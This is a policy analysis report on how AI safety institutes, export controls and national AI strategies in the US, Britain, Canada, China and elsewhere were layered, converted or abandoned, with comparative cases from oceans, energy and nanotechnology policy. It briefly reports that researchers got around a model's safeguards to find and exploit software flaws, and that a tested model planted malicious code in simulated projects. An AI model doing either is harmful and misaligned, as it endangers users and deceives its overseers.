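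The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, and the Commerce Department's director of NIST is one of several officials to be consulted. A year earlier, Commerce had called CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. On cyber risks, at least, stronger agencies now do much of the work the converted institute was supposed to lead.

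Officials finished the voluntary scheme in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret in September. In October, Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare, could not establish which models the scheme covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The British report of December suggests that it did not stop at least OpenAI, because testing GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off would have been hard without the company's help.

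### Export controls as a converted power

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the government signed an order that disclaimed licensing, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The letter covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everybody, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports.

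The reported reason was that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, explains the letter's legal basis. The letter cites a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither text had changed, but the Commerce Department used them in several new ways.

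- **The thing controlled.** A rule from January 2025, which the administration had since abandoned, had covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Commerce had never treated a model as such as a controlled technology.
- **The act controlled.** In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had held that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. Anthropic's customers use its models in just this way.
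- **The people affected.** Letters of this type are fairly routine, but they usually stop an American firm from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one covered every foreigner in the world.

A second letter, sent two weeks after the letter of 12 June, makes conversion the better description. It let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. By then an export law was helping to determine which Americans could use an American product. The 12 June letter alone would leave open the objection that officials had merely applied the law's usual purpose, keeping dangerous technology from foreign militaries, to a new product.

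Conditions for conversion were nearly ideal, because terms such as "technology" and "release" leave officials a lot of discretion, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on public notice and court review. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada still sued, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown notes that a bill pending in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

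Officials also had fewer rules written for dangerous models, because the administration had revoked Biden's reporting duty and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the January 2025 rule on model weights. Just Security concludes that Commerce may have nothing left but private letters to single companies unless it accepts broader safety rules. Abolishing publicly debated rules can therefore make conversion more likely, because when the need returns, officials use whatever law is at hand.

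On 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Because they were withdrawn, a court may never decide whether they were lawful, which would leave the new reading of the law available for future use.

### Approval without a licensing law

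Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, argues that these steps amount to a de facto licensing system. The main evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. No law required OpenAI to wait. Conner believes it did so because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

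Sources with different politics agree. The Center for American Progress is on the left, while *What Should Be Done* (2026) comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right. Its author predicted in early June that the voluntary order would work as compulsory preapproval, and by the end of the month considered the prediction confirmed. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

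There is good evidence that the government approved two companies' releases in the summer of 2026. The evidence on why OpenAI complied is weaker. The company was already discussing its plans with officials and might have agreed anyway, to stay on good terms with them or because it shared their worries. The evidence on whether approval has become routine is weaker still, because the scheme that would show this is secret.

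"Licensing" may also be too generous a word. A licensing law normally specifies which products need approval, what standard they must meet, how long a decision takes and where to appeal. In June 2026, developers had no public rules on any of these points. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result arbitrary and mentions the suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. The government gave no public reasons for choosing one company, so outsiders could not easily tell a justified recall from a political one. Even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

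Just Security had noted that a compulsory scheme would need a statute, existing or new, and that courts would quickly stop any scheme without plausible legal backing. Converting the export law provided an existing statute. Bills before Congress would create clearer powers, but none had passed by early December.

### Hollowed out, or recast as security

Carvao (2025) sees the American institute's new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, took the British institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign of growing interest in military uses of AI, which carry their own security risks. MacKenzie, by contrast, describes CAISI as continuing the old American institute's core mission, and Hogarth says much the same of the British one.

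They partly disagree about what "safety" means. Someone who mainly fears that AI will help people build weapons or attack power grids would say that the work survived in both countries, and that in the United States it gained more force than it had under Biden, whose order could not have taken a model off the market. Someone who is also concerned about unfair decisions and the public's right to know would say that both institutes lost a good deal. Kyle can point to other programmes that deal with bias, but Lutnick named none in his statement.

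But the two countries also differ in ways that don't depend on definitions. Britain's institute kept its researchers and still publishes results that outsiders can criticise. The American institute lost directors and stopped publishing, while agencies that work in secret took over part of its field. On this evidence, Britain's testing commitment survived in a narrower form. The US government's interest in dangerous models had grown stronger by the summer of 2026, but the institute it had set up to study them had become marginal.

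Recasting safety as security can also leave out dangers that involve no enemy. CAISI's 2025 mandate mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' AI systems. Its broader task of assessing risks to national security could cover an American model that misbehaves on its own, if CAISI's leaders chose to interpret it that way. The British letter explicitly mentions that risk, and the British institute published the finding that GPT-6 Astra, an American model, had planted malicious code in simulated software projects.

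## How strong the evidence is that strategies fall apart

The AI policies of Canada, Britain and the United States are too few to show how often strategies fall apart. The closest thing to a count comes from older fields such as transport, food and the environment, where governments have long written strategies meant to unite several ministries.

### A count of failures in other fields

*Holy Grail or inflated expectations* (Candel, 2017) reviews studies of "integrated policy strategies", which are explicit attempts by a government to get ministries to work together on a problem that crosses their boundaries. Most national AI strategies would qualify, but the review includes none. Nearly all its studies concern the environment, sustainable development or food.

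Candel searched two large academic databases in April 2016 for phrases such as "policy integration". He kept English-language studies that examined an actual strategy of this kind and assessed its results. Researchers judged the strategy a failure in ten studies and largely successful in two, and found mixed results in six.

These numbers don't quite match Candel's account of his search. He reports that it left 18 publications and that he then added one it had missed, on South Africa's food security strategy, which would make 19. But his tally and his breakdown of the studies' methods both add up to 18, and the tally includes the South African study. Most likely the search left 17, and the 18 he reports already includes the study he added. One missing study would change little in any case.

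Overlap between the studies matters more, because two of the ten failures are the same case, Australia's Oceans Policy, and three others concern the European Union's attempts to build environmental aims into its other policies. Counting Australia once leaves nine failures in 17 studies, or about half. Candel gives no comparable figure for ordinary policies run by a single ministry, so the tally cannot show whether uniting several ministries makes failure more likely.

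The tally is better evidence that a plan rarely gets ministries to act together than that a coherent policy mix decays over time. Candel separates changes within government from changes in society, and most of the strategies never achieved the changes within government, so they had no coherent mix to fall apart. Britain's 1998 white paper on integrated transport is the extreme case, because the government never carried it out and went back to separate policies for transport and the environment. Sweden did write environmental aims into its national waste policy, but local planners took little notice, and waste incinerators went up in many places.

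Candel groups the causes of failure under six headings:

- **Poor design**, such as vague goals, or new goals layered on top of existing policies.
- **Ministries' own priorities**, including fights over responsibilities and money.
- **Conflict between levels of government.** Austria's provinces, for example, felt that the federal government had forced climate rules for buildings on them.
- **Loss of political interest**, often soon after the launch.
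- **Too little staff or money**, sometimes from the first day.
- **Badly chosen instruments.** Norway used the same price subsidies to improve people's diets and to raise farm output, and farm output came to dominate.

Layering is thus only part of one heading. Most of the other headings describe ministries that carried on as before, which would count as stability under the theory of gradual change.

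Candel harshly criticizes the quality of this research. Nine of the 18 publications have no methods section, and eight more describe their methods only briefly. Several researchers started with a strategy that people already considered a disappointment and tried to explain why. That makes it hard to identify causes, because successful strategies may have had the same turf fights and small budgets, so Candel asks readers to treat his own conclusions with some reservation.

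The best evidence in the review comes from one of its two successes, a review of programmes that combined food and early learning for young children. In Cali, Colombia, researchers randomly assigned undernourished children to one of these programmes, so they could attribute the children's progress to it. But a programme in a city's child care centres is much easier to hold together than a plan for a whole government. The other success is Swedish bioenergy policy, which the researcher judged by a doubling of production over two decades, but higher oil prices or better technology could have contributed to the increase.

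### Australia's Oceans Policy

Australia controls the third-largest area of sea in the world. Separate laws and agencies dealt with fishing, shipping, oil and conservation, and the states shared control of the waters with the federal government. In December 1998 John Howard's federal government published an Oceans Policy to plan all the uses of each marine region together.

*Australia's efforts to achieve integrated marine governance* (Rose, 2008) describes a National Oceans Ministerial Board of five ministers and a new National Oceans Office that answered to them. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture, the office formally opened on 22 December 1999 and was to help produce regional plans with economic, environmental, social and cultural objectives. The only plan to come out was for the south-east, in May 2004.

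In 2005 the government switched to "bioregional" plans, which focus on biodiversity. These plans are based on federal environmental law, and the environment minister alone is responsible for them. That year's budget also ended the office's independence, as Anthony Albanese (2005), then an opposition politician, pointed out, and the environment department absorbed the office.

Joanna Vince, the political scientist who has followed the policy most closely, attributes its failure partly to layering, as Candel reports. The government added the board and the office on top of the existing arrangements for each industry, which kept their own priorities. Vince also attributes the failure to politicians, who took hardly any interest in the policy after government and opposition had easily agreed on it, and who moved to narrower policies to avoid blame. Scientists and campaigners tried to revive the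 original policy but got little response.

The 2005 change is harder to label. Rose describes the government as replacing one planning process with another, which is displacement. But *Marine bioregional plans and implementation issues* treats the bioregional plans as the old regional plans under a new name, with a legal basis and a narrower focus, which would be conversion. Both accounts agree on the facts, so their disagreement illustrates the problem Rocco and Thurston raised about telling the modes apart.

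Vince, Smith and colleagues (2015) conclude that Australia's Oceans Policy fell short of its original aspirations, but that some new approaches took hold in a range of ocean industries. The wider fragmentation remained. In *More than just fish and ships* (2018), the legal centre EDO NSW, working with an animal protection group, complained that different laws, governments and industries still dealt with different problems. Both organisations were campaigning for an Oceans Act, so they had reason to stress the existing system's faults. But Vince's *Ten years of implementing Australia's Oceans Policy* had already found an "unfortunate lack of integration".

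### The Dutch energy transition

The Dutch government started with a more abstract plan, its fourth national environmental policy plan of 2001. As Kemp and Loorbach explain, it had a 30-year horizon and set "ambitions" instead of goals. According to the plan, reaching them would take transitions, or fundamental changes in whole systems such as the energy supply. The method, called transition management, was to agree on a long-term direction, try things on a small scale and adjust policy based on the results. The Ministry of Economic Affairs ran the energy part.

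In *Implementing transition management as policy reforms* (2009), Kern and Howlett used the case to illustrate a version of the theory of gradual change. They describe transition management as a proposal to replace parts of an existing policy mix. Like Howlett and Rayner, they link the way a policy mix changes to how well its goals and means fit together afterward.

The energy project looks more like layering than the replacement its advocates wanted, because the ministry set it up beside an energy policy that continued to benefit established companies. According to *Restructuring energy systems for sustainability*, the project had considerable achievements but risked capture by the existing energy industry, meaning that the companies whose business it was supposed to change would steer it.

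The coalition that took office in 2010 then dropped the transition as a separate policy, replacing an environmental programme with an economic one. According to Elektor's *Energy is too important to be left to politics*, the coalition's agreement did not mention the transition and instead listed energy among nine "top sectors" that would receive targeted subsidies.

Five years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *More coherence needed in energy policy* (2015) called for a more coherent approach to making energy affordable, sustainable and reliable, and for clear choices if the country was to have a fully sustainable supply by 2050. This is useful evidence that the policy mix lacked coherence in 2015, but it does not show that the mix had got worse since 2001, because nobody had applied the same test then.

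In both cases, a government layered a broad plan on top of strong existing policies and later replaced it with something narrower. The cases make the theory plausible but can't test it, because Kern and Howlett chose the Dutch case to illustrate their typology, and Vince studied the Australian policy to explain a failure.

### What comparisons of AI strategies measure

No comparable history exists for a large number of AI strategies. The most thorough comparison is by Faveri and Bhasin, who coded the 74 documents they could obtain in English. Some countries appear more than once because an updated strategy counts as a separate document. For each document, the researchers recorded whether it contained certain goals, approaches and principles, and saved the passage that justified each decision.

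| Element | Strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Respect for human dignity; diversity and inclusion | Fewer than 35 each |
| Public consultation; a focus on laws and regulation | Fewer than 30 each |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |

Governments therefore agree on research and on ethics in general, but differ on rights, public participation and legislation. Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with three regional ones. The match was closest in Africa, where national strategies followed the African Union's. EU members matched the European Commission on economic aims and regulation but gave less weight to diversity and inclusion. The Nordic and Baltic countries shared broad values but few practical measures.

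Such counts depend on how researchers code the strategies. Fewer than 30 of 74 strategies (at most 39 percent) focus on legislation, yet *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* reports regulatory frameworks in 75 percent of its sample, probably because a strategy can mention a regulatory framework without focusing on legislation. The trends over time are also shaky, as Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge, because 18 of the documents date from 2019 and only three from 2017.

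None of this measures whether any one country's strategy is coherent. Two strategies can differ on almost everything and each be coherent, as when one government promotes AI exports with few rules and its neighbour licenses every powerful model and spends little on industry. Strategies that match can also both be patchworks, for example if two governments each promise rapid adoption and strict limits on personal data, and give the two jobs to rival ministries.

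The word "coherence" makes the confusion easy. *Regional and National AI Strategies*, a related conference paper by Faveri and Bhasin, notes that researchers usually study coherence within one country, but then uses the word for similarity between countries. That similarity matters to a company that sells in many countries, but it is different from coherence within one country.

At least 65 of the 74 strategies must both support research and endorse ethical use, since 71 do the first and 68 do the second. Whether these aims conflict depends on the instruments behind them, which the data don't capture because they record only presence or absence. Faveri and Bhasin warn designers about the risk of layering and drift as strategies are updated, but they did not observe either. Their collection includes earlier and later strategies from the same countries, so researchers could run a better test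 by checking whether the parts of the later ones fit together less well.

ECPR's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2026), the abstract of a talk to political scientists in March, comes closer to the question. It makes five propositions:

1. Governments have set out comprehensive AI agendas in national strategies, which vary between countries.
2. The resulting systems of rules and programmes also differ, depending on priorities such as innovation or the protection of citizens.
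3. Where several levels of government are involved, their AI policies complement one another even though some incoherence persists.
4. Governments face a dilemma between promoting AI and regulating it, which leads to competing agendas.
5. AI policies will probably remain incoherent, because optimism about the technology conflicts with data protection.

The last two propositions explain patchworks differently from the theory of gradual change. If the goals conflict from the beginning, a strategy can be incoherent without years of layering, and tidying up its programmes won't fix it. But goals can compete without contradicting each other. A government can want both more medical research with AI and more privacy for patients, and decide how much of one to give up for the other. Its strategy is incoherent only if it promises amounts of each that it can't deliver together. Policies can also be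 untidy and still help one another, as the third proposition holds.

### What auditors have found

Public auditors can see spending records and interview officials, so they can learn more than a researcher who has only the strategy. In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, reported on the EU's AI plans. The EU had aimed for 20 billion euros of public and private AI investment over 2018–2020, then 20 billion a year over the following decade. The auditors found that the Commission had raised its research spending as planned but coordinated poorly with member states and had no proper system for tracking what the investments achieved. The gap in AI investment between the United States and the EU more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over 10 billion euros.

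In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a narrower duty, the requirement that agencies keep lists of the ways they use AI. Twenty of the 23 agencies it reviewed reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of the 20 lists contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Gaps in the lists matter for safety because officials cannot check the risks of a system they don't know their agency is using. The office made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

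The European audit concerns coordination and congruence, because no one could show that the money spent served the goal. The American audit found that agencies had only half carried out a requirement. Both are stronger evidence than a reading of strategy texts. But like the Dutch energy audit, each describes a single point in time, when a new programme with early problems would look much the same as an old one in decline.

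### Four rival explanations

Even where a policy mix has clearly become incoherent, layering, drift and conversion may describe the result without explaining it. Changes of government, federalism, uncertainty about the technology and empty promises could each produce a similar patchwork.

After a change of government, the new party in power might drop or redirect its predecessor's programmes and leave the rest in disorder. This fits the revocation of Executive Order 14110 and the end of the Dutch transition policy. It doesn't fit Australia, where Howard's government published the Oceans Policy and later abandoned it, or Canada, where one party governed throughout. Candel notes that Norway's nutrition policy and Sweden's bioenergy policy survived changes of government. To measure the effect, researchers could compare how many programmes governments close or redirect in the two years after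 elections that the governing party loses and after those it wins. If the numbers are about the same, changes of party are not the main cause.

**Federalism.** Several levels of government make any plan harder to carry out. In testimony from 2002, McPhail pointed out that Australia's oceans office was purely federal despite its name, and described how a fishing industry played state and federal governments off against each other. Yet *Policy Integration and Multi-Level Governance* (Howlett, Vince and del Río, 2017) counts the management of the Great Barrier Reef, in the same federation, as a success. Its failed case is coastal planning in Europe. Of 19 countries, many of them not federal, only nine produced the national strategy that the EU had asked for by 2006, and an earlier study had found no progress in 108 of 182 coastal regions.

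Knowing where a strategy's parts clash would help separate federalism from other causes. If federalism is responsible, most clashes should be between national and regional measures. Another cause is involved if national ministries clash with one another just as often. Canada's safety institute is entirely federal, so the provinces' powers do little to explain why it cannot demand access to models.

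A national AI strategy may look like a patchwork because the government is hedging against uncertainty about the technology. A government that doesn't know which risks will turn out to be serious has good reason to try several programmes and leave the details open. If it is hedging, it should close a programme once it learns that the programme doesn't work. But if an instrument constituency (a group that promotes a particular policy tool) is protecting the money, the programme will probably continue. The best evidence would be a record of what happened to AI programmes after governments' own evaluations found them ineffective. Uncertainty about a new technology cannot be the whole explanation, because governments also failed to hold together their policies on roads and coasts.

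**Some strategies may be symbolic from the start.** Several studies in Candel's review suggest that politicians can gain more from announcing a plan than from carrying it out. A symbolic strategy doesn't decay, because it never had the money or staff to do anything. The first budget after publication and the number of people working on the strategy a year later should show whether it was symbolic. By this test, Canada's 2017 strategy wasn't symbolic, since it came with a budget. Neither was the Oceans Policy, which had an office and produced a plan.

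The test is more revealing when applied to each part of a strategy. A government may fully fund its research programme but never assign anyone to the chapter on ethics. Consistent with this, 68 strategies endorse ethical use but fewer than 30 focus on legislation, and Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing". This gap is not proof, because a government can also pursue ethical use through standards, training or existing laws. If a safety promise never had a budget, a later government that ignores it has not weakened it.

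More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and in Australia at least two probably were. To separate them, researchers would need to track many countries' programmes over time, including countries whose strategies stayed coherent. The people judging whether a strategy's parts fit together should not know which mode of change the country went through, because they may otherwise assume that layering produced disorder.

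### Predicted and observed modes in AI policy

Mahoney and Thelen's theory makes predictions that the AI cases can at least challenge. The table applies the theory's two conditions, how strong the defenders' vetoes are and how much discretion officials have, to seven of these cases.

| AI case | Defenders' vetoes | Discretion | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's research and business programmes, 2017–2026 | Weak | Moderate | Displacement or conversion | Layering |
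| British regulators' mandates, from 2023 | Weak | High | Conversion | Mandates unchanged; an institute layered beside them |
| British institute, 2025 | Weak | High | Conversion | Partial conversion |
| US institute, 2025–2026 | Weak | High | Conversion | Conversion, with signs of decline |
| Executive Order 14110's duty to report on powerful models, 2025 | Weak | Low | Displacement | Abolition |
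| US export control law, June 2026 | Weak | High | Conversion | Conversion, for 18 days |
| EU AI Act's computing threshold, from 2024 | Strong | Low for the number, high for designating single models | Layering or drift | No clear change in effect yet |

The prediction is right in three of the six cases with a clear outcome. Random guesses among four modes would get one or two right on average, so this is weak support. All three correct predictions are cases of conversion, and two of them involve institutes that Britain and the United States founded in the same month for much the same purpose. The ratings for vetoes and discretion are judgements made after the outcome was known, which tends to make the theory look more accurate than it is.

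The theory is weakest at explaining layering. It holds that governments add new policies on top of old ones mainly because opponents can block anything bolder. But Canadian cabinets could have let old programmes lapse, and a British government with a majority in Parliament could have rewritten the regulators' mandates, yet both added something new instead. Even when opponents have only a weak veto and cannot stop a change, a minister may not find it worth the effort.

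The theory also has no mode for abolition, which is how the US requirement to report on powerful models ended. This is a serious omission for anyone concerned with safety commitments, because a president can quickly revoke a commitment made by executive order.

The predictions for strong vetoes are almost untested in AI policy. The EU's threshold is the only such case in the table, and it is too recent to judge. The US Congress has many veto points, but they mostly block new AI laws. The theory covers only changes to existing rules, so it makes no prediction about the federal law on testing advanced models that Congress has yet to pass.

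## What keeps a strategy coherent, and when coherence is worth having

A government whose policies clash can design a whole new mix, which Howlett and Rayner call packaging, or repair the existing one part by part, which they call patching. They borrow "patching" from software, where developers issue small fixes for programs that people already use. Both approaches aim for a mix that is coherent, consistent and congruent.

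Patching can look just like layering because both usually add something, but officials design a patch to make the existing parts fit together. For example, Canada would be patching if it required its certification programme to use the safety institute's tests, because the new rule would make two existing instruments work together. Setting up another body to advise companies on AI safety would only be layering.

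### When each route is open

Packaging suits a completely new field or one that a government is fully overhauling. In most other cases officials have few "degrees of freedom", Howlett and Rayner's term for how easily they can change what already exists. *Policy design and non-design* (2020) also describes deep redesigns as rare, because vested interests and earlier policies usually limit governments to smaller changes.

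Suppose a minister wants to replace ten programmes with a new package and has an 80 percent chance of closing each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of closing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, and on average two programmes survive. The survivors then operate alongside instruments that the minister designed assuming they would be gone, so an incomplete package can fit together less well than the old mix did. The minister could put all ten closures into a single vote, but that gives the ten groups of defenders a reason to join forces.

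Patching is easier to get adopted, but it needs officials who understand how the parts interact and keep reviewing them. Each patch also has to suit the way a country governs. Howlett and Rayner distinguish governing through law, markets, networks, and plans involving large organisations. A production target may work where ministries deal with a few big companies but achieve little where the government mostly relies on contracts.

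An older rule for ordering policy changes is to begin with the mildest tool and move towards compulsion only if it fails. This works only if the government takes the next step when the mild tool fails. Canada issued its voluntary AI code to cover the period before a binding law, but the bill never passed.

### Energy efficiency in Britain and Finland

*Policy packaging or policy patching?* (Kern, Kivimaa and Martiskainen, 2017) compared British and Finnish policies on the energy efficiency of buildings from 2000 to 2014, using databases, documents and 19 interviews.

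Britain added 50 policy instruments and removed 22. Some of its goals were hard to reconcile. Making energy prices reflect the damage that emissions do is a cheap way to cut emissions, but the government also wanted affordable bills. It wanted new homes to be both affordable and zero-carbon. Yet Kern and colleagues found no major inconsistencies between the instruments, despite their number. The harm came from constant change, which left firms and households uncertain and slowed innovation.

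Finland added 16 policy instruments between 2007 and 2014 and had 35 in 2014. Kern and colleagues classify its policy as replacement, combined with patches that helped old and new instruments work together. They conclude that deliberate patching is a promising alternative to introducing a new package.

The comparison is weaker evidence on causes than it looks, because the process is inferred from the result. A mix with coherent goals and consistent instruments counts as replacement, and a mix with neither counts as layering. Finland's label therefore can't show that replacement produces coherence. Britain is classified as drift, defined as goals changing while instruments stay the same. Under this report's definitions, Britain is a case of layering, because it added social and climate goals and dozens of instruments to an older policy.

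### The US nanotechnology initiative

Whichever route a government takes, it then has to keep the parts of its strategy together. Four ways of doing this come up often: a coordinating office with power over budgets, a legal duty to coordinate, regular reviews that can end programmes, and enough staff to analyse the strategy as a whole. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative has had versions of several of these for more than 20 years.

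Nanotechnology, which deals with matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, is relevant to so many sciences that many federal agencies fund it. The National Nanotechnology Initiative began in 2001, and a statute put it into law in December 2003. The U.S. Code's *Section 7502 program coordination* requires the president to establish a National Nanotechnology Coordination Office with a director and full-time staff, which the agencies pay for jointly.

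The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office says it prepares joint planning and budget documents, supports the committee on which the agencies sit, and informs the public. The office depends on these federal agencies for its money and its directors, who come on loan, and it can't move funds from one agency to another.

The timing of its reports shows how little influence this leaves it over spending. The president sent the 2026 budget to Congress on 2 May 2025. The initiative's supplement, which sets out what each agency plans to spend, appeared on 9 April 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *NNI Publishes Supplement to the President’s FY 2026 Budget Request*). By then the budget year was half over, so the supplement could only record the agencies' choices.

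An office with power over budgets could tell an agency to drop a duplicate programme before it was funded. The White House drug policy office has limited power of this kind. Agencies must show its director their drug-control budgets, and the director can declare them inadequate, as the director did with the Pentagon's in 1997. But the president still decides what to request and Congress decides what to spend, so this power has little effect when the director lacks the president's support. Agencies can also satisfy such an office by relabelling work they already do.

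The nanotechnology office may have lasted partly because it threatened nobody's budget. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* puts total funding since 2001 at nearly $47 billion, including a 2026 request of $1.45 billion across ten agencies. Bergeson & Campbell's *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden’s 2025 Budget* reports that President Biden requested over $2.2 billion for 2025, so the request fell by about a third.

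### What a legal duty and regular reviews achieve

A legal duty to coordinate makes an office harder to close, because a new president can't abolish it just by signing an order. The duty also gives officials a reason to keep meeting after their leaders have lost interest. The nanotechnology initiative still reports its spending in five areas because the law requires it.

However, agencies can fulfil such a duty on paper alone. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House report on computing research, serves as the annual report under both a 1991 law on high-performance computing and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Combining the two saves work, and a joint report may well be useful, but a duty to report on programmes does not oblige anyone to make them fit together.

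An office can also shrink while the law that created it stays the same. In December 2024, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* listed the coordination office's director and deputy director among the initiative's leaders. The corresponding list in the *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) includes only an executive secretary from the office. The omission is worth checking because the law calls for a director, but it is only weak evidence that the post is empty.

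Reviews are meant to find programmes that no longer work or that hinder each other. The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office must arrange one every four years through the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and send the results to Congress. The committee for the latest, *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025), was asked to recommend ways to improve the value of the initiative's research and infrastructure. The review calls for "renewed and expanded infrastructure" in its subtitle. That may be good advice, but a review with this task is more likely to propose additions than closures.

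In 2023 President Biden's science advisers recommended that the government consider ending the 2003 law's directives, including the reviews and the annual supplement, as Executive Gov (2023) reported. Both continued in 2025 and 2026. Reviews have more force when closure is the default. Since 1977 Texas has set expiry dates for most of its state agencies, and a commission examines each one before the legislature decides whether to renew it. Even then, an agency's staff and clients have strong reasons to attend the hearings, and few other people do.

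### Staff who can see the whole mix

Noticing that two programmes clash takes people who study the mix as well as the single programmes. British energy policy lacked them, according to Vincent (2017), a former official who worked on it from the mid-1970s to 2001. Vincent recalls that there was no mechanism for learning how earlier schemes had performed. Officials moved on to advance their careers, and inexperienced successors designed new schemes for new ministers with different preferences. The government did know how to evaluate programmes, since in the 1990s it had its energy research programmes independently evaluated on a five-year cycle.

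This is one insider's account, but it fits Kern and colleagues' count of 50 additions and 22 removals. It also suggests that an easy first step for AI policy is to record each programme's purpose before its designers leave.

Analysts' work helps only if someone acts on it. In *The expediency of policy integration* (2019), Candel treats capacity and leadership as separate conditions for getting ministries to work together, and reports that leadership is most often missing. Studies of sustainable development found that governments had often paid for the capacity, but it achieved little when environmental and economic goals conflicted, because leaders had other priorities or lacked the political strength to overcome resistance.

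### Safety research inside a programme of promotion

The 2003 law required the nanotechnology initiative to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns as the technology developed, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop AI that exceeds human capacity. "Responsible development" is one of the five areas in which the initiative reports its spending, and in 2024 it had a group on environmental and health implications. On paper, the initiative integrated safety better than most national AI strategies do.

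In 2012 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, found two faults in this arrangement. Nobody at the centre had the authority to direct the safety research or its budget, so nobody was accountable for carrying out the research strategy. The initiative was also supposed to both promote nanotechnology and find its dangers, and the committee feared that promoting it would get in the way of finding the dangers. It recommended clearly separating the management and budgets of the two jobs.

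The initiative's leadership has since moved further from safety. In December 2024, one of the three co-chairs of its main committee came from the federal institute for research on workplace safety. The 2026 supplement lists two co-chairs, one from the White House science office and one from the Department of Energy. Without a co-chair from their field, safety researchers will probably find it harder to defend their share of a smaller budget, though this change doesn't show that safety research has stopped.

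### China's AI plans and the effect of one ruling party

China had nearly ideal conditions for packaging in July 2017, when its cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The field was new, few programmes had defenders, and no opposition party could block the plan. It set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 and covered research, industry, education, defence and law. Its 2025 targets included initial AI laws and the ability to assess and control the technology's safety. An office at the science ministry was to coordinate the other ministries.

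Additions began within months, when the industry ministry published its own three-year action plan in December 2017. From 2019 the science ministry approved local pilot zones. The internet regulator then wrote binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content, which took effect one after another between 2022 and 2025. In August 2025 the State Council issued a second broad plan, "AI Plus", which the economic planning agency coordinates. It sets targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The State Council did not withdraw the 2017 plan, whose targets also run to 2030.

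One-party rule therefore doesn't prevent layering. It removes two possible causes, opposition vetoes and elections that change the governing party, but neither contributed much to the layering of Canada's policies. Chinese ministries also have programmes to protect, and provincial leaders can gain by launching plans that echo the national one.

Single-party rule may still make it easier to settle conflicts before a rule takes effect. In April 2023, the Chinese internet regulator's draft rules on generative AI made providers responsible for the truth of their training data. Three months later, seven government bodies jointly issued the final version, which instead asked providers to take effective measures to improve the data and exempted systems not offered to the public. The changes look like a compromise between control and growth, and they made the rules more compatible with China's industrial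 goals by making them less strict. Outsiders could see little of the bargaining behind them.

### Four dimensions that move separately

Both cases are hard to describe as simply coherent or incoherent, and Candel and Biesbroek offer better terms. They treat policy integration, or getting separate fields to deal with a shared problem, as a process with four dimensions. Each can advance or retreat at its own pace, even while another moves in the opposite direction. In South Africa, for example, a food security strategy set goals across several fields, but the ministries' involvement lagged behind. Agriculture dominated the implementation, and health and nutrition were left largely unaddressed.

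The table gives a rough judgement of the American and Chinese cases on each dimension.

| Dimension | What it covers | US nanotechnology | China's AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Whether leaders see a problem that no single ministry can solve | Yes, since 2001 | Yes, since 2017 |
| Involvement | Which fields take part, and how often they deal with each other | Many agencies on a standing committee | Many ministries and provinces; the lead body has changed |
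| Goals | How many policies adopt the shared aim, and whether their goals are compatible | Common spending areas, with promotion and safety together | Growth and control side by side |
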